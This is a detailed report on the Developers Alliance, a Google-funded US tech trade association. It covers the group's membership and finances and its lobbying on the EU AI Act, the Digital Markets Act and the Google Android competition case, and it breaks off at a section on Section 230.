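# The Developers Alliance and its lobbying on EU and US technology law

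## What is the Developers Alliance, and who pays for it?

The Developers Alliance, registered as the Application Developers Alliance, is a US trade association that lobbies on technology law in Washington and Brussels and presents itself as a voice for software developers. Jon Potter and Jake Ward started it in Washington in 2012, when the smartphone app industry was young. It has since taken positions on patents, copyright, privacy, platform regulation and artificial intelligence. Google is a member and helps to fund it, so watchdog organisations count it among the groups that promote the largest platforms' views to lawmakers under a more sympathetic name.

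### Trade associations and the EU register

Companies in one line of business fund a trade association, usually through annual dues, to represent their shared interests to lawmakers. Its staff write position papers, meet officials, sign joint letters and file court briefs. This gives small firms representation they could not afford alone, and lets a large firm have its argument made by a group that speaks for other companies too. Trade associations are common and lawful, and US tax law has a category for them, the business league. Disagreements among members cause problems because the association can take only one position and its larger members often pay more of the bill.

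In Brussels these bodies sign up to the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which lobbyists declare their aims, staff, funding and spending. Registration also gives them access to EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), a Brussels watchdog, asked the register's secretariat to ban ACT, a different group that also speaks for app makers, and noted that a ban would limit ACT's access to the European Parliament and its meetings with Commission officials.

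Lobbyists fill in their own register entries, and outsiders often find the errors. The code of conduct requires registrants to keep their information "complete, up-to-date and not misleading". Bank (2020) quoted this passage in *Alerts to the EU Transparency Register Secretariat*, a batch of complaints made on behalf of the German group LobbyControl. Under the guidelines, organisations should also list the associations they belong to, so a company's entry may show its membership of a lobby group even when the group's own entry omits it. Corporate Europe Observatory (2020) found that Google listed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, among its memberships, but the think tank's entry did not mention Google. Such gaps are common. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that most participants with known Big Tech ties at workshops on the EU's Digital Markets Act had not disclosed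 them.

The Developers Alliance joined the register on 26 September 2014, according to LobbyFacts' *Application Developers Alliance (Developers Alliance)*, a data card that reproduces the group's entry. The card lists two lobbyists whose combined time equals 1.25 full-time posts, one pass to the European Parliament, nine meetings with the European Commission and a head office in Houston, Texas, at what appears to be a rented mailbox. It has no spending figure. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the register changed its format in September 2021 and LobbyFacts cautions that the change interrupted its own updates and may have left blanks where the register has a number. The other figures are also from a single point in time, but they indicate a small Brussels operation.

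### From Apps Alliance to Developers Alliance

Potter had spent 12 years running the Digital Media Association, whose members included Apple, Pandora and Amazon, as Digital Media Wire's *Jon Potter* records. According to Fierce Network's *Jon Potter*, the founders started the Alliance because they felt that app developers had no collective voice in discussions among platform providers and device manufacturers.

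The Application Developers Alliance formally launched on 3 January 2012 and announced a founding board of 18 about three months later (Application Developers Alliance, 2012). The board included Don Dodge, a developer advocate at Google, and executives from Research In Motion (the maker of the BlackBerry), AT&T Interactive and CBS Interactive. It also included the heads of small software firms, such as Todd Moore of TMSOFT and David Simon of Woobaa Games.

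Besides lobbying, the group held more than 50 events in its first year and built DevsBuild.it, an online library on subjects such as funding and marketing. It began European services in early 2014, according to the IT History Society, and by the autumn of 2015 it had staff in the United States, London and Brussels, Eggerton reported in *App Board Taps Ward*. The article also reported that Potter had resigned unexpectedly the month before and that the board had made Ward president. Ward left at the end of July 2017. Bruce Gustafson took over the next day and still held the post in the group's tax filing for 2024.

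The group first shortened its name to the Apps Alliance. It appeared as the App Developers Alliance in a joint court brief with Engine Advocacy (2017), a lobby group for startups, and by February 2019 it was filing as the Developers Alliance. Its tax returns and EU registration still use the full original name.

### Paying members and free members

Waters (2012) reported in *New AppDev Alliance Launches* that individual developers could join for free by registering on the website, and that companies' annual dues would fund the organisation. According to Waters, Ward still promised that developers would "drive the bus". Members got a private social network, event listings and discounts, including 10 percent off cloud hosting from Rackspace, whose developer evangelist Robert Scoble had a seat on the board.

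The group's reported membership grew quickly. In the spring of 2012 it claimed 4,500 individuals and 45 corporate members and sponsors. By July, Taft (2012), in *Flurry, Twilio, Ooomf and Meemo Join Application Developers Alliance*, reported 8,000 developers and 90 companies. Potter (2013), in *Protecting Innovators From Patent Trolls' Favorite Bullying Tactic*, testified to a Senate subcommittee that November on behalf of more than 30,000 individuals and 145 companies. The 2015 figures were more than 60,000 individuals and more than 200 companies. The group seems to have stopped updating its count after May 2017, when it claimed a network of "more than 75,000 developers". It repeated that figure in court briefs of February 2019 and January 2020.

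Free sign-up on this scale is evidence that the group offered something developers wanted, and it gives the group people to survey and bring before lawmakers. But it is poor evidence that those developers authorized the group to speak for them. Someone who registered in 2012 for a hosting discount was not taking a view on European platform law ten years later, and may have forgotten joining. To establish that it speaks for these people on a given bill, the group would have to show that it asked them and what share answered. A paying company differs because it decides every year whether the association is still worth the money.

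In its EU register entry, the group openly lists platforms, device manufacturers and carriers as members alongside developers, designers and publishers, and also offers developers "a collective voice". These members may well want the same thing on patent lawsuits or data transfers, but not on app store commissions, which developers pay to the store's owner.

### What the tax filings show

Most US tax-exempt organisations must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. ProPublica's *Application Developers Alliance* collects the group's returns from 2012 onwards. The fiscal years up to 2017 ended in November, and the table leaves out a one-month return for December 2017.

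| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.23 | 2.92 |
| 2013 | 2.95 | 3.35 |
| 2014 | 5.65 | 5.58 |
| 2015 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| 2016 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 2017 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| 2018 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| 2019 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 2020 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 2021 | 2.83 | 1.20 |
| 2022 | 1.65 | 3.03 |
| 2023 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 2024 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Revenue peaked in 2014, the year of the European expansion, and had fallen by more than three quarters by 2018. The developer network that the group advertised grew over the same period, which fits an organisation whose income never depended on individual members. Revenue more than doubled in 2021, and in 2022 the group spent $3.03 million, the most since 2016. About $780,000 of that went on pay. ProPublica's summary does not break down the remaining $2.25 million or so, and we cannot infer from the timing alone what it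 was spent on.

By 2024 revenue had dropped to $250,454, less than a twentieth of the peak. Gustafson, the chief executive, received almost $450,000 in pay and benefits that year, far more than the group took in, so it drew down its reserves. ACT reported revenue of $15.5 million for the same year, about 60 times as much, according to ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*.

ProPublica's summaries do not identify the companies that pay the group. In 2012 the group reported nearly all its income as contributions, and from 2013 it reported nearly all of it as "program services", a heading trade associations commonly use for dues. Income under that heading was exactly $1,155,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024. Such round totals would be unusual if hundreds of small firms were paying modest dues. They look more like a handful of large payments, though the filings cannot confirm this.

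### The documented funders

Google is by far the best-documented member. Dodge was appointed in 2012 and listed as a director until the fiscal year that ended in November 2017, although the returns do not give directors' employers. The Alliance later confirmed Google's membership in two briefs to the US Supreme Court in *Google v. Oracle*, a dispute over Google's reuse of parts of the Java programming language in its Android system. The Developers Alliance (2019) urged the court to hear Google's appeal, and the Developers Alliance (2020) argued that Google should win it. In a footnote to each brief, the Alliance states that Google was a member and "took no part in the preparation of this brief". It states in another footnote that only the Alliance and its lawyers contributed money to the brief. That rules out a payment from Google for the brief itself, but does not show how much Google's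 ordinary dues contributed to the organisation's running costs.

The most recent evidence is Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*. It names the Developers Alliance among the politically engaged groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from Google's US policy team, but gives no amounts. The list includes well over 200 organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and many local chambers of commerce, so being on it shows that Google funds a group but very little about influence. Google says in *Transparency* that it respects the independence of such groups and forbids them to use its dues for "political expenditures". Google covers its lobbying under a separate heading, so the ban seems to concern election spending and would leave an association free to lobby with Google's money.

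For other companies, the evidence is older or vaguer. Research In Motion, AT&T Interactive, CBS Interactive, Twilio (a maker of communications software) and Flurry (an app analytics firm) joined in 2012. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, which draws on the EU register, includes the group among the affiliations of 20 top companies but does not show which companies belong to which groups. The group appears twice, once under its full name and once under its short one, perhaps because two companies entered it differently. None of these documents lists Apple, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as a member or funder of the Developers Alliance, and none gives a dollar figure for any company's payments.

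### A second legal entity and a relaunch

The collapse in revenue in 2024 may overstate the group's decline. Lucido's *Developers Alliance* summarises the 2024 return of a separate Washington nonprofit with the same name, its own tax number and three unpaid officers. This nonprofit took in $361,000 that year and spent nothing. Its stated mission, to advocate for software developers through information and contact with policymakers, is similar to the older group's. Money and activity may have been moving from one group to the other, but neither Lucido nor ProPublica links the two.

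Legis1, a service that tracks US lobbying, puts the Application Developers Alliance's lobbying spending at about $2.5 million since 2013. That includes $610,000 to one outside firm, Majority Group, over 11 quarterly disclosures since October 2023. At that average rate, the firm's 2024 fees would be about $220,000, but the older body spent only about $94,000 that year on everything other than pay. Either someone else paid part of the fees or one set of figures is wrong. Legis1 is the weaker source here, since it describes the group as Apple's opponent on app-store bills, which the group's own statements contradict.

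Those statements came with a change of leadership. After running a developer platform called Data Protocol, Ward returned in February 2025 to chair a new board (Hainzinger, 2025, *Developers Alliance announces new board chair*). Two months later, three independent app developers joined an advisory board: Adri Ofman of the animation app FlipaClip, Sean Higgins of the habit-building app BetterYou, and Mariah Smith, a former lead Android engineer at Trala (Hainzinger, 2025, *Developers Alliance announces new advisory board*). Their role is to help shape the group's advocacy, and Hainzinger doesn't mention any power to decide it.

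An unofficial copy of the Developers Alliance's *The Changing Policy and Tech Environment* shows the group's website as it stood in February 2026. The group promised to launch "Alliance 2.0" "in the coming months" and set out four themes: data privacy, AI regulation, competition and age verification. It also offered surveys of developers, briefings for legislators and guidance on how to lobby. In 2019 and 2020 the group had pointed the Supreme Court to an online directory of its members, but the 2026 site's menu has entries for mission and leadership and none for members. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Developers Alliance*, last modified in April 2026, lists the organisation as active and located in Washington.

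It is unclear whether the Alliance still has a Brussels office. The Org's *Karina Stan* lists Stan as director of EU policy and head of the Brussels office since June 2019. Lexxion's *Karina Stan* gives her the same title, but neither profile has a date showing that she still holds the post. She came from Romania's mission to the EU, where she had led negotiations on an earlier EU law about how platforms treat the businesses that use them. The 2026 website copy does not mention a Brussels office, and the older body ended 2024 with net assets of $57,122, too little to keep an office open for long without new money.

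## What did it ask for in the EU AI Act?

In Brussels, the Developers Alliance has lobbied on AI mainly by signing joint statements with larger trade associations. The most important dates from 27 November 2023, when EU negotiators were in the last weeks of work on the AI Act and still disagreed about general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Lawmakers had to decide how to divide the legal burden between the companies that make the models and the firms that build on them.

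### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems by their use and set four levels of risk (Schyns, 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*). It banned a few practices, such as social scoring. Systems used for purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement were classed as high-risk. Their providers would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before selling them. By one estimate, high-risk systems made up 10 to 15 percent of all AI. Chatbots faced only transparency rules, while spam filters and video games were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

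General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, because the same language model can power a spam filter or a tool that ranks job applicants. At first the Commission saw no need to define them, since "only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. A firm that used a model for a high-risk purpose would bear the duties instead of the model's original developer.

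In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed requiring providers of general-purpose systems to comply with the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and security, Tech Monitor reported. Some governments welcomed this, while others wanted these systems excluded from the Act. In late 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to them but left the hard questions to the Commission, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In the European Parliament, Green and Left members wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while right-of-centre groups wanted duties only for firms that adapted a model to a high-risk purpose.

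Suppose a start-up rents access to a large language model and builds a tool that screens CVs. Hiring is a high-risk use, so someone has to check the training data for bias, document how the system works and test its accuracy. The start-up has never seen the training data, and the model's maker, which has the data, may not know that anyone is screening CVs with the model.

### The statement of November 2023

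The Developers Alliance signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) with five other associations: BSA, which represents business software companies; CCIA and ITI, two technology associations with US roots; DOT Europe, which represents large internet companies; and eco, a German internet industry group. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act less than two weeks later.

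The signatories objected mainly to having separate rules for general-purpose AI. They wanted the Act to regulate uses according to risk, "not the types of technology being used". They lost on this, since Article 53 of the final Act puts duties on the provider of every general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever its customers do with it. Providers of ordinary models have fairly light duties. They must produce documentation and have a copyright policy, but they don't need a conformity assessment. They ended up with more obligations than under the 2021 draft but fewer than France had proposed in 2022.

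The six associations also opposed a special class of "high impact" models unless its criteria were clearly linked to the risk of the systems that firms build with them. They wanted any technical measure to rest on scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They lost here too, as Article 51 creates a class of models with systemic risk and presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A maker can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 25 models above the threshold in February 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

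The signatories were right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. A hospital could use a model below the threshold to sort emergency patients, and a games company could use one above it to write dialogue. But lawmakers created the class for a different problem, the harm that a very capable model could spread through many products at once. A regulator can learn how much computation went into a model before anyone has built those products. The complaint about consultation is harder to answer, because negotiators settled on the threshold at the end of closed talks.

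Few app developers will ever train a model on this scale. The rule could affect them indirectly if model makers pass on their costs or release products later in Europe. Dropping the class would have directly helped only a few very large developers, including Google, an Alliance member.

The signatories got most of what they wanted on information sharing. They asked for a formal mechanism through which model makers would tell firms that deploy AI about "model capabilities and limitations", so that those firms could comply with the Act. Article 53(1)(b) requires model makers to give such documentation to any firm that intends to build the model into an AI system. A company that only uses the finished product still has to rely on its supplier. This request most clearly serves app developers of all those in the statement, because it would give the start-up with the CV tool some of the information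 it lacks.

The Alliance opposed new copyright rules in the Act and lost. It argued that EU law already covered training data through the Copyright Directive, which allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and that nobody had assessed the impact of adding more rules. The final Act requires model makers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. The policy largely concerns existing obligations, but the public summary was new and gives rightsholders a way to find out whether they have grounds for complaint.

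The associations were more successful in asking for a "co-regulatory process" in which companies and outside experts could inform how the rules would work. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code with input from many interested parties, and model makers can use it to show that they comply. The code came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

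None of these results can be traced to the six signatories. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 already required makers of foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models, to give documentation to the firms building on them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), published four days before the six associations' text, also named general-purpose AI as a sticking point. The US government had pressed the Council on the subject in September 2022. Schyns found that members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 different lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Because so many parties made overlapping requests, a match between a request and the law is weak evidence of influence. The defeats are equally hard to interpret, because the rules might have been stricter without the lobbying.

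### The argument over who bears the cost

Industry groups were arguing for sparing model makers well before November 2023. In the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021), CCIA, ITI and eight other organisations gave the example of a company that offers an open tool for detecting deepfakes. If a police force adopts the tool, the tool becomes part of a high-risk system, but its maker may know nothing about the police work and be unable to meet the resulting duties.

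BSA led a statement by ten associations that urged EU institutions to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act (BSA 2022). According to Tech Monitor, the group gave the example of a tool that extracts information from documents ranging from university transcripts to government forms. Its developer would have to assess the risks of many sectors in advance and keep monitoring how customers used the tool, and the monitoring could conflict with data protection law. Neither BSA's announcement nor Tech Monitor's report lists the ten associations, so they don't show whether the Developers Alliance took part. Schyns identifies one signatory besides BSA, the start-up network Allied for Startups.

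The reasoning behind both examples is sound but incomplete. Risk depends partly on use, and the firm that chooses the use is best placed to judge the risk. A rule that covers every possible use also burdens makers whose customers do nothing dangerous. Google made much the same argument to the Commission in 2022.

Adam Leon Smith, a UK industry representative in the EU's work on AI standards, disagreed. He told Tech Monitor that a general-purpose component can cause the harm the Act was meant to prevent, and that the risk may be greater when someone uses it in a way its developers did not foresee. He also thought the burden was overstated, because the draft let developers avoid the duties by adding "an extra line or two" to their instructions to limit use. That option addresses the concern about developers who want nothing to do with high-risk uses, but it does not help a firm that needs a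 model for such a use.

That firm was the main concern of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies and is unrelated to the Developers Alliance. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argued that leaving model makers out would move the cost of compliance onto their small customers. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models, while hundreds of smaller ones may build on them. If the maker checks a model once before selling it, customers do not each have to pay for the same checks.

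The group also argued that small firms could not do some of this work however much they spent. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training data (Article 10), document the system fully (Article 11) and ensure that it is accurate and robust (Article 15). A company that uses a model only through an online interface has no access to the training data. It also cannot guarantee that the maker managed risk and quality properly during development, as Articles 9 and 17 would require, and would have to rely on the maker's assurances.

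The 2026 *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, from more than 40 associations, cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. The associations used these upper limits to argue for lighter rules generally. The same figures also support the DIGITAL SME Alliance's case, because they show how much a small company could have to pay when the duties fall on it.

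Some large associations preferred to let model makers and customers divide the responsibilities by contract. An undated industry statement, also titled *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* and written while the Parliament was still preparing its position, asked for "contractual freedom" along the value chain. This works when both sides can bargain, but a start-up that rents a model from one of a few suppliers will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

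The disagreement is therefore about whether information from the maker is enough. The Developers Alliance and its co-signatories accepted in November 2023 that firms using a model need facts that only its maker has. The DIGITAL SME Alliance also wanted makers to bring their systems into line with European requirements "as much as possible" before selling them. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other bodies also wanted rules for the original developers, covering the whole life cycle of a model, and gathered 57 further signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The final Act requires all makers to disclose information, but only those with the most powerful models have to reduce risks. The start-up with the CV tool gets its documentation but still has to carry out the high-risk checks itself.

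### The separate case for open source

Open-source developers publish code, data or models for anyone to use and change, often without selling anything, and they feared that the Act would treat their projects as commercial products. GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, made this case in 2023 with Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future, as GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* explains. They argued in their joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, that open sharing lets academics, regulators and the public examine AI systems and study their bias and safety.

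Their requests were more specific than those of the trade associations. According to Tech Brew (2023), they wanted lawmakers to clarify that posting components on an open repository is not a commercial activity, and to allow limited testing of models in real-world conditions. They objected to a provision that would require developers of foundation models to show full control of the development chain, which they called an "insurmountable" barrier for open-source projects. They proposed tiers of duties for foundation models rather than a complete exemption.

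The final Act has tiers of this kind and a partial exemption for open-source models. Osborne's guide sets out who has to do what:

| Duty of the model's maker | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
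| Adopt a copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a maker must use a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. Makers who charge for a model lose the exemption, but a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) states that posting components on an open repository does not in itself count as making money from them. The GitHub coalition had asked for something close to this.

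The exemption also has a drawback for app developers. A firm that builds on an ordinary open-source model has no right to the documentation that Article 53(1)(b) guarantees to users of closed models. Many open-source projects publish this information voluntarily, but a small company that needs it for a high-risk product cannot require them to provide it.

The Developers Alliance does not appear to have published its own position on open-source AI. Its November 2023 statement does not mention the subject, although BSA's allies had warned in 2022 that the Act could severely affect open-source development. This is surprising for a group that says it speaks for software developers, because the copyright and documentation rules directly affect many of them. Other organisations did the detailed work. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* describes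 how it took part in drafting the Code of Practice and pressed for changes when the first draft contained terms that open-source projects could not meet.

### Other statements and the Digital Omnibus

The Alliance took part occasionally in this campaign. It did not sign the October 2021 letter, the undated statement on contractual freedom, or the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which 15 associations published on 29 September. All five of the Alliance's later co-signatories signed the joint call, asking lawmakers to cover general-purpose models only in high-risk applications and to protect open-source AI. Two months later, the Alliance supported a very similar position on general-purpose models, so its absence is not evidence that it disagreed.

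In April 2025 another group of associations called for a simpler Code of Practice and for legal certainty for companies that modify existing models. The Alliance is not among the signatories listed in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025) or in the slightly different list in Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*. Smaller developers often adapt models that others have trained, so the Alliance could have spoken for them on this subject.

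The Developers Alliance (2025) made its fullest statement on AI in its own name in response to a US government request for ideas on a national AI plan. It called for a single federal approach to "the risks of the most powerful models" and for states to handle specific risks from consumer apps. This is in tension with its position in Brussels 16 months earlier, when it opposed singling out highly capable models without a clear link to risk. The two positions are compatible if the federal rules rest on demonstrated risks, but the submission does not explain how officials should decide which models are most powerful.

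In the same paper, the Alliance criticised a Colorado law that requires companies to assess their AI systems for discrimination each year. The law regulates a harmful use of AI, the approach the Alliance had defended in Europe, but the Alliance argued that discrimination was already illegal and that small companies could not easily afford the assessments. This objection was more directly about small developers than most of the November 2023 statement.

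On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the package as an attempt to solve implementation problems and lighten the regulatory burden. On 10 April 2026 the Alliance and 14 other associations, again including BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe, eco and ITI, published their *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

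The Developers Alliance supported fixed dates for the high-risk rules and wanted products such as machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws where these overlapped with the Act. It asked for a 12-month grace period before companies had to label AI-generated content, including for systems not yet on the market. It also wanted to exempt systems not classed as high-risk from registration in an EU database, and it backed a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. None of the requests concerned the duties of general-purpose model makers under Article 53. Labelling and registration matter to ordinary app developers, who may add an image generator to a product without training a model.

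The Council and the Parliament agreed on a final text on 7 May 2026. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint appeal with other civil-society groups, urged lawmakers to reject the text, saying it weakened the Act and rewarded industry lobbying. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The April statement's signatories had wanted fixed dates, but both institutions had backed them before the statement appeared.

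## What has it said about platform law in Brussels and Washington?

Platform law sets app developers against app store owners more directly than the AI Act does, because it affects how much developers pay to reach their customers. The Developers Alliance has criticised the EU's Digital Markets Act, backed Google in court against a €4.3 billion fine, and defended the US law that protects online services from lawsuits over users' posts. Other developers, including some very large ones, want stricter rules for app stores.

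### What the two EU laws mean for developers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules for gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission designates because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Apple and Google are gatekeepers for their app stores. Each gatekeeper reports on how it complies, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

A game studio that sells a €10 upgrade through a store with a 30 percent commission keeps €7. If it charged €8 on its own website, both the studio and the customer would gain, but store rules have often stopped developers from telling customers about such offers. The Coalition for App Fairness' *benefits for the app store ecosystem* lists this restriction among developers' main complaints. Article 5(4) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let developers promote outside offers, a practice known as steering, free of charge.

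Gatekeepers must also let people install apps from outside the gatekeeper's store. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, stressed this requirement in a joint submission on Apple's compliance. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* lists the options EU developers have had since 2024, including outside payment systems, rival app stores and downloads from their own websites.

An AI assistant can't compete on equal terms with Google's if only Google's can use certain functions of an Android phone. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android's AI features to rivals, according to *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), which criticises the approach on security grounds.

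The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising and the wider risks of very large services. An app that hosts comments or reviews must give people a way to report illegal material and must tell users why it removed their posts. Small companies are exempt from many of the further duties for platforms. Developers who sell to consumers must also give app stores their contact details, which the stores must display.

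### The Alliance's criticism of the DMA

The Alliance's board chair, Jake Ward, criticized the DMA in a statement published on 16 April 2025, *Developers Alliance reacts to european DMA investigation* (Harris, 2025). Ward said the Commission's findings of non-compliance would make app developers' work in Europe "even harder and more expensive". He also accused the EU of spending more than a decade "stifling the success of American tech companies" instead of supporting its own technology sector.

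Ward did not name the company or the case, but he probably meant the Commission's preliminary findings of non-compliance against Google's parent, Alphabet, on 19 March 2025. The Commission made no other non-compliance findings between February, when Ward became chair, and its decisions against Apple and Meta on 23 April, a week after Harris published the statement. It objected that Google Search favoured Google's own services and that Google Play stopped developers from freely steering customers elsewhere. It accepted that Google could charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but thought it charged too much for too long.

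These findings imposed no duties on developers. If Google complied with the part about Google Play, developers could advertise cheaper offers and would probably pay Google less. The part about Google Search mostly concerned companies that compete with Google's services in areas such as travel and shopping. Some of these companies have apps and would benefit from better placement in search results.

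Costs could still reach developers indirectly, most clearly if a gatekeeper that loses commission introduces another charge. Apple did this with its Core Technology Fee, which ARTICLE 19 criticised because developers had to pay it even after leaving the App Store. This kind of fee can fall on developers who previously paid little, such as the maker of a popular free app. But the gatekeeper chooses the fee, and the Commission can challenge it.

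Gatekeepers may also hold back new features in Europe. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that a delay to Apple's Siri AI had turned the DMA into a consumer issue. Developers who want to build on a delayed feature have to wait or maintain a separate European version of their app. Developers can keep using the store's payment system, but if they take payments themselves, they must handle refunds, fraud and perhaps sales tax.

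Ward's prediction could therefore come true, depending on how Google responds, but his statement did not explain how the costs would arise. The Commission was also slow to act on the findings. In mid-March 2026, the open letter *Two Years of Non-Compliance with the DMA* (2026) was still asking it to decide the Google Search part of the case.

The Alliance made a narrower point to the Commission that month. According to MLex's *DMA’s ‘link-out’ rules risk harming users, Developers Alliance warns* (2026), it wrote that links from apps to content "not owned or controlled by the developer of the app" would put users at risk and hurt developers. This concern is reasonable, since a link could lead to a fake payment page, and people who lose money that way may stop trusting links in honest apps. The argument is much weaker against links to a developer's own website, where the developer controls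 the page and has a reputation to protect.

The Alliance made both statements after the DMA took effect, so they do not show what it asked for while lawmakers were drafting the act between 2020 and 2022. Neither statement deals with the DSA.

### Supporting Google in the Android case

The Alliance supported Google more directly in a long court case over Android. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using contracts with phone makers and network operators to protect its search engine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a press release, describes what the contracts required:

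- Phone makers that wanted the Play Store had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- To get licences for the Play Store and Google Search, they had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
- Some phone makers and network operators received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

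Google challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Bloomberg reported that in 2019 the court let the Alliance join the case on Google's side, together with CCIA, the phone makers Gigaset and HMD, and the browser company Opera. German publishers and the search companies Seznam and Qwant were among those supporting the Commission. The court's judgment (General Court of the European Union, 2022), which also lists the Alliance as a supporter of Google, annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing, upheld the rest and set the fine at €4.125 billion.

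Google appealed, and the Alliance supported it again. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) summarises the Alliance's arguments, which mainly concerned the ban on unapproved versions of Android. Google publishes Android's basic code, so anyone can modify it to make a new version, known as a fork. The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on phones that carried Google's apps, but objected that the contracts also stopped phone makers from selling incompatible forks on devices without those apps.

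The Alliance argued that the General Court had gone beyond the Commission's decision. The court had discussed Google's refusal to license its own programming interfaces, which let apps use Google services, to the makers of incompatible forks. The Commission had accepted that Google did not have to share them. Under earlier EU rulings, the Alliance said, refusing to license intellectual property breaks competition law only in exceptional circumstances, and nobody had shown any here. It added that developing intellectual property is a legitimate way to compete, and that courts should rarely weaken the incentive to invest in it.

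The Alliance also said that the Commission should have done a counterfactual analysis, examining how the market would have developed without the contracts. If phone makers would have avoided incompatible forks anyway because they wanted Google's interfaces, as Google argued, the contracts made little difference.

The Court of Justice rejected these arguments on 2 July 2026. It found that the General Court had reworded the offence without changing it, and that the refusal to license the interfaces was part of the background that helped explain why phone makers signed the contracts. It also held that the Commission does not always need a counterfactual analysis to prove the effects of a company's conduct and can use other evidence. The court dismissed the whole appeal, confirmed the €4.125 billion fine and left the Alliance to pay its own legal costs.

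Some developers had a reason to support Google's contracts, because they have to test their apps on every version of Android their customers use, and incompatible forks add to this work. But a successful fork could also give them another app store and another group of customers. In the appeal judgment, Google, Gigaset and HMD make the argument about protecting Android from fragmentation. The arguments attributed to the Alliance concern intellectual property, the limits of judicial review and the Commission's method of proof, and would have helped Google just as much if the Alliance had no developer members.

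The Alliance's position also contrasts with the one it took in *Google v. Oracle*, where it supported Google's freedom to reuse Java's programming interfaces without Oracle's permission. The two positions can be reconciled, because copying the outline of an interface is different from demanding access to the software behind it. Both positions favored Google, which needed to be free to copy interfaces in the United States and to refuse access in Europe.

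In one earlier case, the Alliance supported limits on Google. The Application Developers Alliance's *In the Matter of Motorola Mobility, LLC and Google Inc* (2013), a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, backed a proposed settlement over the use of patents needed to follow technical standards. The Alliance took no position on the facts of the case. Since Google had already agreed to the settlement, the comment is weak evidence that the group would oppose Google in an ongoing dispute.

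### Section 230 and the US bills

Section 230 is a 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. It also protects services that remove posts in good faith. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Section 230 should not cover YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos.

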